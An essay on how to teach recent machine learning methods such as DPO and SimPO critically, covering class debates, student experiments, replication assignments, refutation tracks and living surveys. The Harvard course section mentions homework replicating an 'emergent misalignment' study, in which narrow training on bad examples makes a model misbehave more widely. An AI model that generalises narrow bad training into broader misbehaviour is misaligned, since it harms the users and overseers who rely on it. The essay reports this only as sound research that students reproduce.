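NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, now has an Education Track. In the *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Educational Resources*, the organisers ask for teaching materials on concepts from the past few years and exclude well-established ones such as backpropagation. One of their examples of a good submission is an interactive explanation of DPO. Submitters must name at least three recent papers that use the concept, but they don't have to name one that compares it with an alternative. The organisers are stricter about tutorials,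 which should cover "a sufficiently mature area of research or practice" (*Call for Tutorials 2026*).

Three papers that use DPO are enough reason to explain how it works, but they don't justify teaching that one of its successors beats another. For lessons that make such comparisons, the organisers could also ask for an independent comparison.

### Debating a paper

One way to teach a new method without endorsing it is to have students debate it. In Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), a seminar on AI safety and alignment, panels of three to five students debated a research paper for 30 to 45 minutes. A presenter summarised the paper in at most eight minutes. Two critics then attacked it and two proponents defended it, as if reviewing it for a conference, before the rest of the class joined in. Each student took part in two debates, which together made up 35% of the grade.

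Critics had to name the missing experiments, not just call the existing ones unconvincing. In a debate on SimPO, for example, a critic could have asked for DPO runs with β below 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that DPO did best at such a value on one model. The rule also partly addresses the worry behind BlueDot's impression that discussions go better when people try to improve a proposal, since naming a missing experiment suggests an improvement.

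The audience scored each paper before and after the debate, on a scale like the one conference reviewers use, and the teachers shared both sets of scores. A change in the scores shows that the debate persuaded people, but not that it made them more accurate. A teacher could check accuracy by choosing an older paper that other groups have since retested, such as one of the metric learning papers, and hiding the retest results until the second scores are in.

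Students can also only debate what they know about. For the interpretability class in February 2025, Princeton suggested eight papers on sparse autoencoders, but none of the papers comparing them with simpler tools that were appearing at about that time. Students could propose other papers, but a critic who hadn't heard of those results would have had to think of the missing baseline on their own.

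### Experiments in class

Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard in autumn 2025 had students run experiments as well as read about them. In his *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak promised a focus on measurement and scale, and said students should ask whether each safety method would work better or worse as models grow. That is a good question to ask about DPO's variants, since Li's ranking of methods changed between small and large models.

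To join, students had to complete homework replicating a version of a study of "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. Harvard reimbursed up to $40 of computing costs.

A group of students also presented a small experiment at each lecture. A few weeks into the term, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that these were going well and that it was useful to present failed approaches too, because people usually hear only about the "final product". The experiments took time, though, and when a group exercise overran, Barak had to move that day's experiment to the next lecture and skip some material.

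Barak also worked part-time on OpenAI's alignment team and acknowledged a potential conflict of interest. He invited speakers from several other organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the evaluation group METR. One student still complained in Harvard's course evaluation (2025) that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel", and that putting recordings of almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversy. Most classmates seem to have disagreed, since 27 of the 29 who answered the question felt comfortable expressing views on controversial topics. But the complaint points to a real risk that students can run careful experiments on a company's method every week without ever discussing whether it is worth using.

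The 35 students who gave the course an overall rating scored it 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department. They were less happy with the feedback on their work, which nine of 32 rated fair or unsatisfactory. Feedback matters more in a course built on experiments, because students who get little of it may never find out that an experiment was unsound. None of the questions on the form tested whether students had become better at judging evidence.

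The same is true of a seven-week course at a Japanese university, where students planned safety evaluations but did no programming. *Beyond Prompting* (Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reports that 16 of the 19 students who answered a survey felt they had at least somewhat achieved the goal of reasoning about ethics and safety. Another 16 students didn't answer. The paper calls the design "feasible and effective", but the survey supports only "feasible".

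### Replication assignments

The University of Amsterdam has built a course around repeating other people's experiments. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes the course, which about 150 master's students a year take full-time for a month. Teachers choose 10 to 15 papers with public data and experiments that can run on one graphics processor. Groups of three or four students rebuild a method and rerun its experiments. If the original code is available, they must also extend the work, for example by trying new data.

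In the second year, the teachers added 5% to the grade of any group that submitted its report to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which reviews and publishes replication studies. Of 32 groups, 30 submitted, and the challenge accepted nine of their reports, out of 23 accepted worldwide. These acceptances are better evidence than a satisfaction survey because outside reviewers judged the work. They show that some students could produce a publishable replication after a month with close supervision, but not that the students judged other papers better afterwards.

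The supervision took a lot of staff time. Teaching assistants met every group for half an hour twice a week, for a total of 128 hours over the month, and they read the papers beforehand and commented on drafts. Students had already taken four machine learning courses, and the Amsterdam team thought the project wouldn't have worked without that preparation. A beginners' course with two hours a week couldn't run the project this way.

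Replication can also make students too suspicious. One wrote that the course gave insights into the trustworthiness of papers, "which is apparently not great". Another planned to be more critical "as many papers are not reproducible". Some of the failed replications were probably due to the students' own mistakes. A reviewer of one report couldn't tell whether the group had failed because of a different set-up or because of errors in their code. Amsterdam gave the same paper to several groups to save the assistants' time, which may also reduce cynicism because a group that fails can see whether another succeeded.

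Several groups could also pool their results. At about $3 a run, the average in Li's study, Harvard's $40 would pay for six runs each of DPO and one variant. If scores vary as much as Li found, one group could reliably detect only a difference of about four points, while 32 groups together could detect one of about two thirds of a point for roughly $1,150. The teacher would have to tune both methods first, and each group would have to run both on the same machine, since scores can shift from one machine to another. *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship* (Pownall, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes psychology students at several universities who combined their undergraduate projects into larger studies and said in feedback forms that they valued the experience.

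Coding agents have changed what such an assignment tests. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) describes agents that replicate a paper's computational claims from the paper's materials alone. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face (2026) invited the public to use agents to reproduce papers from ICML, another large conference, one claim at a time. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026), 1,221 people took part. At least one claim failed or was disputed in 23% of the papers they examined, but teams got conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later showed that some of the reported failures were mistaken.

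Working code is therefore no longer good evidence that a student understood the paper. Teachers can instead grade students on how well they chose a claim to test, whether they checked the baseline's tuning, and how they explained any result that differed from the paper's.

### Evidence from other subjects

Pownall and colleagues looked for evidence that teaching open and reproducible research changes students. They screened 866 papers and kept 36. They had hoped to measure the teaching's effects, but found so few experiments that they described only what it was associated with. Many of the studies relied on interviews, questionnaires or students' comments.

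One study they describe included a comparison group. All the students attended lectures on reproducibility, and 22 also analysed real data for non-profit organisations. These 22 showed no clear difference in attitudes, confidence or planned research behaviour from the 18 who had only the lectures, though their comments suggested they better understood what files a journal might require. With groups this small, the study would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. It therefore gives no reason to think that practical work helps, but it is also only weak evidence that such work is useless.

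Science teachers also use refutation texts, which state a common mistake and then explain why it is wrong. A teacher could use one to correct the reversed explanation of β, because the mathematics gives the right answer. Refutation texts suit the claim "SimPO beats DPO" less well, because there is no established answer to put in its place.

### A place to publish refutations

Teachers can include only the contrary results they can find. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025), by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, argues that the big conferences have no good way to attach a correction to a published paper. One researcher discovered that a new training algorithm had beaten a popular one whose settings were badly tuned, but posted this only on Twitter, thinking the field wouldn't value a paper about it. A lecturer who searched the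 published literature would have found the claim without the correction.

Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to review critiques in a separate track and link each one to the paper it criticises. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the original authors could reply. Conferences already accept critical papers, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers are often indifferent to them and that critiques need their own standards.

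A refutation can also be wrong. Critics of a method for protecting image classifiers from deliberately misleading images first reported that it didn't work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. A lecturer who had taught the refutation straight away would have dismissed the method before the evidence settled.

NeurIPS has since adopted something similar but narrower. *MLRC 2026* (2026) announced that the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge would become an official track, and that failures to reproduce a result were as valuable as confirmations. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper first. The challenge dates from 2018, so the track may owe little to the 2025 proposal.

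The NeurIPS reproducibility track is for studies of whether results can be reproduced or generalised, while Schaeffer and colleagues also wanted papers that dispute only the conclusion drawn from a result. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) limits the track to claims published since 2025, so a failed replication of the 2023 DPO paper wouldn't qualify. Researchers will present the first papers in Sydney this month, and it is too early to know whether lecturers will use them.

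### Surveys that people keep up to date

Lecturers would find contrary results more easily if surveys were revised whenever such results appeared. Lin and colleagues propose surveys of this kind, called "Dynamic Live Surveys", but haven't tested the idea. The person who starts a survey would set its scope, main questions and founding references. A language model would then watch for new papers and benchmark results and add summaries within hours. Experts would correct the summaries, reorganise the categories and write the critical comparisons.

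Each change to the survey would show the editor's name, the time and the previous text. Editors who disagreed about the categories could develop a separate version, which would replace the main one only after review and a vote. A fixed copy every three or six months would give people something to cite. The survey would not fit easily under arXiv's peer-review rule, because editors would start changing the text as soon as reviewers had approved it.

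Editors would also have to watch for changes to old papers. Gorbatovski and colleagues, for example, dropped their claim about ASFT from the 2026 version of their paper. Software that only looked for new papers would have left the claim in the survey.

Such a survey would probably become less reliable once its experts lost interest. Lin and colleagues suggest rewarding them with badges and authorship of the fixed copies, which may not be enough to keep busy researchers checking other people's claims for years. If they left, the software would keep adding inventors' claims from new method papers, so the survey would look up to date although nobody was checking it. The survey should therefore show when a person last checked each claim.

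### One syllabus entry, rewritten

The same information would fit in a syllabus. A typical entry might read, "SimPO removes the reference model, corrects for answer length and consistently outperforms DPO." The table gives a fuller version based on results described earlier.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | SimPO trains models to give better answers than DPO does, without a reference model. |
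| Comparison behind it | Its inventors tuned both methods on four starting models. SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where another model judges the answers. |
| Scale tested | 7 and 8 billion parameters. |
| Strongest contrary result | Gorbatovski and colleagues tried lower values of β for DPO. SimPO led by only 0.8 points at 8 billion parameters and trailed by 0.9 at 3 billion. |
| Date | Evidence as of December 2026. |

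The strongest contrary result comes from Gorbatovski and colleagues, who found a smaller difference than Li did but tuned both methods. Li found a much larger gap on a small model, but with settings that suited SimPO badly. A lecturer has to read all three papers to see this, which could easily take an afternoon for one entry. Students could draft the entries as coursework, and next year's class could check and revise them.

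Beginners may find all this confusing if they mainly want to know which method to use. The lecturer can tell them to start with plain DPO and explain that it is a sensible default but hasn't been proven best. Only methods that students might have to choose between need the full entry, so the derivation of DPO doesn't need one. Nobody seems to have tested whether students choose better after reading entries like this. But students can at least see who tested the method and on what models, and if the date is two years old, they know to look for newer results.
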